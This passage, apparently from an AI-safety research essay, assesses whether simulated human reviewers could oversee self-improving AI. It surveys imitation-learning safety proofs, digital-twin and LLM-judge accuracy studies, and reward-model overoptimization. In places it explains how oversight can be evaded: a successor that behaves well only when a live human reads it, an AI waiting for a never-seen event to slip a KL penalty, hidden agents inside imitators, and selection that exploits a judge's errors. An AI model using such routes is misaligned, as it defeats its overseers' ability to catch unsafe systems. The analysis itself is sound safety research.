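t²s / [log(t²s/27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

This limit approaches zero as *p* does. If something would be unlikely enough with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, even though the imitator started out knowing nothing about her.

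"Unlikely enough" is extremely demanding. Suppose there are two actions, accept and reject, and the true model starts with a probability of 1%. Setting *α* to 0.01% keeps the true model in the top set with a probability of at least 99%, and *s* is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. The limit on the probability of a bad event within 50 decisions falls below one only if the event's probability under the person is smaller than one divided by a 1 with about a million zeros, and no reviewer is that reliable. This example is not in the paper. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on *w* disappointing and suggest raising *w* by letting the imitator watch the person first.

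The imitator may do far better than the formulas guarantee. For the travel agent, the limit on the cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start equally likely, while the imitator asked about 487 questions. The theorem shows that an imitator of this kind can work in principle, but it doesn't give developers a usable error rate.

### Which assumptions fail in a fast loop

The theorem requires that a person be available whenever the imitator queries her. If the imitation runs at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's wait for her lasts about six weeks of its own time. She must also catch up on whatever it has done since its last query. In a discussion of the household proposal, a commenter told Cohen that real people could not see everything a much faster imitation observes. Cohen replied that they might have time to review only the last 100 or so actions, and he withdrew an earlier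 suggestion that the imitation could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought it would still be competent at the other tasks he had in mind.

New kinds of successor would produce the most questions, because the candidate models have had no chance to learn about them, so the imitator would save very little time on the decisions that matter most. It is good for an overseer to ask questions about unfamiliar successors, but developers in a hurry would be tempted to turn this behavior off.

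Another assumption is that the true model of the person is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model will differ somewhat from the person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. If every candidate in the top set makes the same mistake about her, the candidates agree and the imitator doesn't ask her. Christiano's random reviews could catch some of these confident mistakes, so it would make sense to use both methods.

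Developers would also have to choose *α* without knowing *w*, and they would need enough computing power to track a huge number of candidates. The paper shows that the imitator is computable if the candidates are programs that run in linear time, but that is still far from practical.

The guarantee about bad events also requires what the authors call fairness: an action must have the same effect whether the person or the imitator chose it. In their example of a sales representative, the environment seems unlikely to respond differently to the two. A successor under review might have a strong incentive to do so. If it can tell when a living person is reading its answers, it can behave well for that person and exploit the simulator the rest of the time, and the guarantee no longer applies.

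Even if every assumption held, the limit on the imitator's chance of causing the bad event would be relative to the person's own chance. If a reviewer would accept one dangerous successor in five, the imitator could do the same and stay within the limit.

### Could the imitation itself be dangerous?

Clymer's critics expected early simulations of a researcher to scheme. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think this is unlikely for a sufficiently advanced model trained only to imitate people. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow everyone to die if they had it. A model that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and training pushes the model to imitate people well.

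Cohen and Hutter go on to answer six arguments to the contrary. One, based on work by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a model might contain a hidden agent with its own goal, which imitates people well during training so that training won't change it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the only useful thing the hidden agent can do is pass on that part's answer. They say this takes no ability, so further training should gradually remove the agent and put its parameters to better use. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive, because it depends partly on how developers build the network.

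Another argument, from David Krueger, is that "do this in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "do this as a person would". An imitation that learned the simpler description might look for the best possible way, which could involve seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to explain all its training data, and that a model which attributed the data to a person in most situations and to a perfect planner in a few would be strangely complicated. They add that even very careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world as a precaution.

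These replies are fairly persuasive about an imitation that takes over by its own actions, but much less reassuring about one that approves successors. No person has ever controlled humanity, but people often approve things they shouldn't, so a very accurate imitation might approve a dangerous successor after a quick look at its scores.

In a later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about what an imitation does in new situations. They consider an imitator that weighs every computable model of a person and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Each model has a counterpart that behaves identically until something happens for the first time and then does something completely different. The person's past behaviour can't rule out the counterpart. If the counterpart's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least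 2⁻²⁰, or about one-millionth, of the first model's probability.

An imitator that merely acts on its beliefs would very rarely follow such a model. The danger comes from adding a second AI that tries to maximize a reward while staying close to the imitator. Developers commonly enforce this closeness with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the AI's actions give that it is not the imitator. If the imitator gives a strange plan a probability of 2⁻²⁰, following that plan every time adds only about 20 bits to the penalty over the AI's whole lifetime. The AI can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue its reward almost without restriction, even if the person would never have acted that way.

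More data hardly helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also trained a language model, Mixtral, in this way and found that the second AI exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

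The paper's theorem is about an AI that chooses its own actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a loop that searches for successors a simulator will accept. The two cases are still similar, because a self-improvement loop regularly produces things that have never happened before, and repeated attempts can make a very unlikely wrong approval likely. The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. According to the paper, no one yet has the tools to test this remedy in practice, because computing the asking imitator exactly would take too much computation.

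### Is the predictor playing a part?

Yudkowsky's alien actress has to be smarter than her character because estimating probabilities takes more work than acting. If a reviewer would write a particular sentence one time in 1,000, estimating that probability by simulating her would take several thousand runs. A predictor must also account for what the reviewer has already done. If it does this by discarding simulations that don't match her last ten choices, and each choice has a one-in-ten chance of matching, only one run in ten billion survives.

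No practical predictor can work like that. It has to find shortcuts, which means understanding her well enough to calculate what she is likely to do without simulating every step. Wyeth, who accepts the argument, is not sure that such a predictor would have long-term aims beyond prediction.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky claimed in 2023 that a model that can simulate a person planning how to reach a goal must contain the ability to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the planning part then identifies gaining control over people as the best way to reach its goal, and takes that control. They object that a planning procedure only returns a plan. If it works out which emails someone should send to get computers manufactured, nothing gets manufactured until someone sends them. The imitation uses the procedure to work out what a person would do, given her situation and the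 actions available to her, and there is no reason for it to carry out a plan for controlling its own computer.

Even if that reply is right, an actress without any ambitions could still make a poor overseer. She plays the reviewer from her own theory of the reviewer's character, which fits in familiar cases. When a new kind of successor appears, a simulation of the reviewer would react as the reviewer would, but an actress would have to guess, and training has never corrected her guesses about such cases.

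In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth replies that the gap closes as prediction approaches certainty. If the model's information completely determines someone's next action, one run of a simulation shows both what she will do and that its probability is 100%. Training then does not favour an actress over a simulation. Wyeth suspects that there may be an attractor around perfect prediction, meaning a model that gets close enough will tend to become a simulation. That is why he wants to supply brain recordings.

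For a long task, the model would have to predict each choice with near certainty. Suppose a review involves 1,000 choices. If the model can predict each one with 99% confidence, the chance that a single run reproduces the most likely review is about one in 23,000. At 99.99% confidence, the chance is about 90%. These figures are illustrative and are not Wyeth's. People are also least predictable when they find a decision difficult, so the reply is weakest in the cases where an overseer's judgement matters most.

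This reply is also in some tension with the rest of Wyeth's plan. He would make the brain recordings older as training went on, which would again make the person harder to predict. The plan seems to require that the model has already become a simulation by then and stays one. Wyeth regards this as a fairly conventional problem of how neural networks generalize. Dai was sceptical because machine learning models have notoriously performed poorly outside their training data, and he had not heard of much progress on the problem.

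### Can an imitation learn as a person does?

A reviewer who spends six months judging successors will learn things during that time. In an exchange with Wyeth that began in 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person very well, but he did not think it could capture how she works out new things over weeks and months. He thought that a plan based on imitation would therefore lose a great deal of capability.

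Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns by playing against itself. It has four steps:

1. Train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and stop.
2. Record how it played at every stage on the way there.
3. Train an ordinary neural network on this record, so that it learns to imitate AlphaZero's improvement.
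4. Freeze the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), let it continue the pattern, and see whether it reaches 3500, far above any human player.

Byrnes was sure that imitating a person at one stage of learning would not reproduce the person's later progress. Copying AlphaZero at an Elo rating of 2500 is easy, but AlphaZero gets from 2500 to 3500 by playing millions of games and adjusting its weights after them. He thought a person goes from a confused idea of a subject to expertise by the same sort of process.

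Wyeth agreed that the claim was false for current methods. But he thought a future imitation learner could pass if it had access to the same chess simulator and played about as many games. He argued that AI could not match people in all areas until somebody solved *continual learning*, in which a system keeps learning as it works. He saw no reason why a solution would help imitation much less than other kinds of AI. Without one, the dangerous systems that worried him would also be less likely to appear. Byrnes replied that those systems might use a method that has nothing to do with imitation, just as AlphaZero could have mastered Go even if no human had ever played it.

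Byrnes's other objection was about safety. If developers add a separate learning procedure to an imitation, the result is only partly an imitation. He gave the example of a Pac-Man player trained on people who are kind to the ghosts. If it keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind. A simulated reviewer that kept learning from how quickly successors improved might lose its caution in the same way.

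Wyeth answered that he instead meant imitation to be the only objective throughout, with the model learning as it worked because the person it imitates does. He conceded that this would need a very good method of continual learning as a starting point. They settled on a clearer description, in which developers start with a large family of possible learning methods that includes the way a particular person learns, and imitation could in principle find that method. Byrnes accepted this but set aside whether such a family was plausible. He asked why, if it existed, Wyeth would need anything more elaborate than a million fast copies of one good researcher. Wyeth thought it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since no one has lived that long and it isn't clear what would count as faithful.

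Byrnes later gave the argument its own post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He calls it a narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can never reach superintelligence. In the comments, he adds another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

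His reason is that the model's weights stay the same while it reads. Each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the books again from the beginning, using a limited number of layers. It can't understand eigenvectors until it understands matrix multiplication, and there are more such steps than layers. A student's brain would change as she read the same books, so after a few weeks, sentences that had been gibberish would make sense.

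One commenter replied that the model could write itself a good explanation of a matrix and build on it when producing later words. Further training could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that the notes are only more text, and that a library full of unread textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician. The commenter accepted that current models would fail the test but thought future ones might pass. Another commenter found Byrnes convincing. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment, so for now both sides are relying on plausible intuitions.

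The dispute matters more the longer the simulator has to work without new human data. A snapshot of a competent reviewer might be enough for a review that would take her two days. It would be much less suitable for judging generation 30 if she would have learned to do that only by working through generations 10 to 29. If Byrnes is right, developers will have to keep bringing the reviewer up to date and updating the simulator from her, which regularly puts a living person back in the loop.

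Developers could adapt the AlphaZero test to find out how often a simulator needs new data. They would train it on a reviewer's first six months of work, give it the cases and information she received over the next six, and compare its verdicts with hers month by month. If agreement on the difficult cases started to fall in the third month, they would need new data from her at least that often.

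## How well do current models predict human judgement?

No published study seems to have measured how well a model predicts an expert's verdicts on successive versions of an AI. Researchers have tested models on simpler predictions, such as when someone will correct a coding agent, how a survey respondent will answer, and which of two research ideas a scientist will prefer. The models often predict routine judgements and a group's average opinion well, but they are much worse at predicting what a particular person will think of something new.

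### Predicting when a researcher will object

The closest case is *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that helps coding agents learn from users' corrections. Its main experiments used simulated users, so the paper also checks the simulation against records of five real AI researchers. The simulator is given a profile of the user's preferences and the interaction history. It works out which preferences apply, decides whether to object to what the agent has done, and checks for violations it overlooked. If it objects, it writes the correction.

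The test covered 790 moments. At 357 of them the researcher had corrected the agent, and at the other 433, which Zhou and colleagues chose to match, the researcher had not. They calculated each score separately for each researcher and then took the average:

- Recall was 0.953, meaning that the simulator objected at about 95% of the moments when the researcher did.
- Specificity was 0.940, so it stayed silent at 94% of the moments when the researcher did.
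- Precision was 0.864, so about 86% of its objections coincided with a real one.
- Rule recall was 0.668. In about a third of the real corrections, the simulator's feedback did not identify the preference behind the correction.

The F1 score combines precision and recall:

2 × 0.864 × 0.953 / (0.864 + 0.953) = 0.906

Zhou and colleagues give no baseline, but a simulator that objected every time would score about 0.62, so theirs clearly does better. The score also depends on how often the researchers object, and nearly half the moments in the test were corrections. If a researcher objected at only 5% of moments and the simulator's recall and specificity stayed the same, she would share only about 46% of its objections.

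The lower score for reasons matters more for an overseer. If a simulator rejects a successor for the wrong reason, the developers may fix something the reviewer didn't mind and leave the fault that would have bothered her. The preferences in the paper were also fairly simple, such as a request to clean up temporary files before finishing.

Even a model that has been told someone's preferences may not apply them. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave six models a full list of one user's rules. The models satisfied 55% of the relevant checks, up from 32% without the list. Turning the rules into explicit tests that ran during the work raised the rate to 70%. The models were writing code rather than imitating a reviewer, but a simulator with a reviewer's standards in its prompt could easily fail in the same way.

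### Simulating survey respondents

Most research on simulating individuals uses surveys. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins and the people they simulated then answered new questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm. The studies measured 164 outcomes and had 1,784 different participants in total.

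Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their digital twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. The last figure is not significantly different from the twins' score, so giving the model hundreds of the person's other answers added almost no accuracy.

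Twins given more than demographics were better at distinguishing between people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with their owners' answers, compared with 0.15 for twins given demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but their answers now show which person gave the higher answer. Similarly, a simulator might correctly predict which of two reviewers is stricter but incorrectly predict how much risk either would accept.

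Some of the twins' errors would be a particular problem in an overseer of AI. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they simulated, and tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. When they rated the creativity of ideas, they gave human ideas lower ratings because humans had produced them. On questions with correct answers, they tended to answer perfectly where the people they simulated made mistakes. A reviewer's twin might therefore predict that she would notice a flaw that she would miss.

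Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do much better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys and experiments. The 2026 revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations. The table shows how often different methods predicted a participant's exact answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The simulations had no access to the answer they had to predict. The last column shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered again two weeks later.

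| Method | Accuracy | Relative to participants' consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
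| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The combined simulation reaches a relative accuracy of 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer achieves 75%. The simulation therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that simple rule and the participants' own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues originally found a relative accuracy of 86% using interviews and surveys together, though changes to the questions may account for part of the increase to 92%.

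The participants' consistency is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. Suppose a reviewer would accept a borderline successor on nine days out of ten. Her verdicts on two different days would agree 82% of the time, while a simulator that always accepted it would agree with her 90% of the time. A simulator can therefore score above 100% relative to her own consistency by leaving out her occasional changes of mind.

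The two studies also had different results on whether twins capture what is particular to an individual. Peng and colleagues found that a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it simulated. In Park and colleagues' study, the combined simulation matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the generic model matched them 64% of the time. A better language model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many things the participants had never seen before, which is closer to what a reviewer faces with a new successor.

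Park and colleagues' results were much worse when participants made decisions with real money. In five economic games, the combined simulation had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Two hours of someone's life story therefore gave no advantage over the average in predicting what they would do in these games. Deciding whether to accept a successor is more like these games than an opinion survey, because the decision has consequences and the reviewer's beliefs may conflict with what her employer rewards.

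*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested judgements more directly by checking whether an AI twin would like the same people as its owner. It built each twin from the owner's other calls. For 355 held-out pairs of people, it had their twins talk and compared how much the twins liked each other with what the real people had reported. The simulated meetings contained information about how well people would get on, but training a model on the owner's speech did not make its judgements more accurate, and in a second, exploratory round it made them less accurate. A simulator can evidently learn to sound more like a reviewer without getting better at predicting her judgements.

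### Predicting groups

Models are usually better at predicting how many people in a group will hold an opinion than at predicting which people will hold it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the predicted and real distributions to match. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the paper's specialised model.

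A simple baseline also did well on another set of held-out questions. The specialised model's error for particular groups was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% from assuming that each group matched the national figure. So most of the model's accuracy came from predicting the national figure.

Individual errors also don't always cancel out in a group. Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and estimated that asking about ten real people would have given an equally good average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a related problem in personality questionnaires, where models could achieve a low average error by staying close to what people in general would answer.

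This limits what developers could learn from a simulated panel. A model might correctly predict that three out of ten reviewers will reject a successor, but not which three. If the developers have chosen to model one particularly careful reviewer, the panel's average is little help.

### Centaur and brain emulation

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to predict people's behaviour across many tasks. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and the rest for testing.

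Centaur predicts a participant's next choice after seeing the instructions and what that participant has done so far. Its average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the real choices were to the model, was 0.44. This corresponds to giving the real choice a probability of

e^(−0.44) ≈ 64%

Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training, predicted people's choices better than specialised models from cognitive science or Llama without the extra training. The specialised models assigned an average probability of 57% to the choices people made (a geometric mean across choices), and Llama assigned 56%. Centaur also did better than the specialised models when the experimenters changed the story around a task or added a third option. On logical reasoning, which its extra training data did not cover, Centaur assigned an average probability of only 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

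A model can predict a person's next choice well without simulating that person well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) sets out the objection that a model might rely on a participant's past choices and ignore the task. Similarly, after a long run of acceptances, a verdict predictor could predict another acceptance from the run alone.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a related weakness when Centaur acts as a participant, with each choice following from its own earlier ones. In tasks from its training data, it predicted people well but was poor at reproducing characteristic patterns in their behaviour. On a card-sorting test outside that data, a specialised model beat it, and Centaur made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like results from running Centaur this way, including an average score of 54.1 in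 one task, against 52.8 for people. But a model can reach a similar final score through different behaviour, which is a problem for any imitation that has to carry out a long review by itself.

After its additional training, Centaur's internal activity also became better at predicting participants' brain scans, although it had never trained on any. This is still very far from whole brain emulation. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not record everything that determines how neurons behave. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so there are no figures for how closely an emulated reviewer's judgements would match the original person's.

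### Models as judges of safety and research

Developers already use language models to judge AI outputs, usually without trying to imitate a particular person. On routine safety questions, these judges often agree with people. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one judge agreed with the majority of human evaluators about whether an answer was safe in 95 of 100 cases. Another agreed with the majority in 93 of 100 cases about whether the model's reasoning showed any awareness of safety.

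The harder cases were those where the reasoning and the answer did not match, such as when unsafe reasoning led to a safe answer. The automated system reported 18 mismatches, and people agreed with 15 of them. People disagreed with five of the 82 cases where it reported no mismatch. The system therefore seems to have missed five of the 20 mismatches that people saw, even though its overall agreement with them was 92%. The numbers are small, but these are the cases a reviewer looking for deception would care about.

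Agreement can also vary a lot between judges and languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 185 responses. Their agreement on whether a model had complied unsafely had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), with 0.92 for English and 0.82 for Chinese. But in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), the older model GPT-4o was right only about half the time as a judge and caught about 22% of unsafe responses. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only on easier material could have badly overestimated its accuracy.

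Judgements of research are usually harder to predict. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. Three AI judges from 2025 used the same instructions and rating scale, but the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. Telling a judge about the scientist's own ideas helped only slightly. The judges tended to rate everything slightly above the middle of the scale, so their ratings hardly separated good ideas from bad ones.

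Training on the scientists' ratings worked much better. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist would rate higher. It was right 62% to 69% of the time on pairs it had not seen, depending on the field and the quality being rated, while the best ready-made model of this kind scored between 49% and 55%. For comparison, pairs of reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which paper was better 61% of the time, though they were judging finished papers. The result suggests that real verdicts contain information about scientific taste that a general language model does not supply by default, and it supports collecting a reviewer's verdicts instead of just describing her in a prompt.

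Other studies give very different figures. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared expert and model judgements of whether research questions were non-obvious. Two experts agreed on 60% of 50 samples, while agreement between an expert and a model was as low as 22%. The experts found many AI-written questions narrow and too close to the background papers. The models may instead have favoured questions that were merely worded as if they filled a gap in the literature.

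*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found better agreement when a model compared research reports written by AI. It matched individual experts' verdicts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs of reports, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. More importantly, a model can beat this human benchmark without understanding any individual expert. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of giving the majority's answer, two experts agree

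0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time, and a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each of them 70% of the time. That would be useful for predicting a typical expert, but much less so if a developer wants the one reviewer who tends to notice what everyone else misses.

Judges can also do well on one part of a review and badly on another. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a judge correlated moderately with experts (0.55) on whether a literature review covered the expected papers. It did poorly at judging whether the evidence supported the review's claims and whether its research suggestions were good. On overall usefulness, it gave human drafts an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2 drafts a score of 2490, although the experts had ranked the human drafts first. The AI reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine also favoured AI writing.

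Some of this disagreement arises because people also disagree with one another. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, with reviews for the journal *Nature Communications*. AI and human reviews overlapped much less for the journal, but so did reviews by different people. However, two of the AI models gave accepted and rejected papers very similar scores, which disagreement between people is unlikely to explain. To interpret low agreement between a model and human reviewers, developers need to know how often the reviewers agree with one another on the same cases.

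### Testing a simulator on a withheld generation

None of these studies had people decide whether a system more capable than themselves should replace an earlier one, and none included a self-improvement loop that repeatedly adjusted the material to win the simulator's approval. Going from surveys or routine safety labels to that situation would be a large distribution shift. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictors that perform alike on ordinary validation data can behave differently under stress tests. Research on self-improvement does not supply this evidence either. Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of reused improvement mechanisms focus more on gains in capability than on whether people can still intervene effectively.

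Developers could test the missing case by withholding a later generation of models. (The design here is my own, though parts of it draw on published suggestions.) It would have four steps:

1. Experts judge successors from several generations of an AI. The developers record their verdicts, reasons and requests for further tests.
2. The developers train a simulator of each expert without any data from the latest generation. They also hold back some cases from earlier generations.
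3. They freeze the simulators and store their predictions for the latest generation before the experts see it.
4. The experts judge the new cases, and several weeks later they judge a sample of them again.

The language model behind each simulator should also be older than the withheld generation. Otherwise its training data may include public opinions about the new models, some of them from the experts themselves. Peng and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem when their twins reproduced a well-known psychological effect in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it. The tasks should include some on which the new generation outperforms the experts, because the main difficulty is judging systems they don't fully understand.

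*Work Agents* (2026) proposes testing a professional's twin on held-out decisions and comparing it with an agent that only knows the person's preferences. For an overseer, developers could add the majority verdict and another expert's verdict as baselines. If the simulator did no better than these, there would be little evidence that it had captured anything distinctive about the reviewer's judgement.

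The main result would be the change in agreement between generations. Suppose the simulators agreed with their experts on 90% of 200 held-back cases from earlier generations and on 75% of 200 cases from the new one. If the cases were independent, the 15-point drop would have a margin of error of about seven points, so it would probably be real. The experts' second verdicts would help explain the drop. If the experts had stayed consistent, the simulators would have failed to predict their judgement of the new generation, and more expert verdicts on such systems might help. If the experts had begun to contradict themselves, a better simulator would be of limited use because they would have no settled judgement for it to copy.

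## What happens when successors are selected for the simulator's approval?

A simulator could do well on a withheld generation and still fail in use, because those test cases would not have been selected for its approval the way successors are in a self-improvement loop. The loop proposes many designs and builds on the ones the simulator accepts, so the simulator's mistaken approvals shape every later generation.

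### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Say a simulator wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe designs, its errors are independent of one another, and the loop tries 200 unsafe designs. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the loop also produces two safe designs and the simulator accepts both, the simulator classifies about 99% of the 202 designs correctly. But it accepts about four designs on average, and half of those are unsafe.

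The 87% figure assumes that the simulator's errors are independent. If the 200 designs were small variations on one idea, the simulator would probably judge them all alike, and the chance of it approving an unsafe one would stay close to 1%. But a loop usually tries something different after a rejection, and one that learns from its rejections could get an unsafe design approved sooner than independent guesses would.

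Many loops rank designs by score instead of accepting or rejecting them. Each score reflects both the design's quality and some error, so the top-scoring design tends to have a large error in its favour. Chen and colleagues work out an extreme case in which no proposal is better than the initial system. If the loop scores 99 proposals and accepts each one that beats the current score, it accepts about four on average. If the errors are normally distributed, the final score is higher than the first by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error.

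Better statistics can remove much of this illusion. Chen and colleagues describe REUSE, Sun and colleagues' rule for accepting changes, which accounts for repeated use of the same tests. In live experiments, it cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero. The rule protects against lucky scores, but it would not help if the judge consistently overrated a certain kind of design.

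Selection can still improve the designs if the judge's errors are purely random. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among 100 designs appears about 3.5 standard deviations better than average and is actually about 1.8 better. The outcome is much worse if the judge makes its largest errors on rare, bad designs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare, poor and overrated. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Stronger selection for the score first raises it to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the choice settles on one of the overrated outputs.

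### What experiments on reward models found

Developers of language models have met this problem with reward models, a kind of verdict predictor that predicts how people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed reward model, called the gold model. They trained other reward models as proxies for it, then optimized a language model for the proxies' scores. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

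They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the language model's outputs before and after. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back where it started at a *d* about 2.7 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it peaks at a divergence of about 20 and has lost all its gains by about 148.

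Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is closer to choosing among successors than reinforcement learning is. Per unit of divergence, it improved and over-optimized faster than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 200 designs once produces a divergence of about 4.3, so doing it in each of 50 generations adds up to about 215. This sum is an extrapolation, not a result from the paper. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty on divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

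*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold model only stands in for human labels, so applying this experiment's results to deployed systems needs some caution. However, work that followed the experiment found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula still fitted when GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

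*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward based on surface features of the answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, but the true reward never rose. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

Evaluators with more reasoning ability do not always resist over-optimization better, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A human imitation that reads transcripts and writes long memos might therefore fail under selection just as a simple verdict predictor would. Developers would have to test it under selection to find out.

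### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what selection does over many generations. His model is a tree of programs in which each program designs its successors and no branch leads back to an earlier program. *Qₘₙ* is the probability that program *n* designs program *m*, given that it designs a successor at all. People do not control this probability, because it follows from how program *n* runs. They do control its fitness *fₙ*, the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. If *yₙ(t)* is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

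yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

In a loop with a simulated overseer, the simulator's verdicts would set the fitness.

A program's own fitness does not determine how its descendants will do. Let *Zₙ(s)* be the total amount of descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of program *n*. Harris defines the *lineage exponent* as

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A program's exponent is the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation in the long run. For example, program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's is ahead by 4 to 3, and it keeps doubling while A's stays the same size, so the exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

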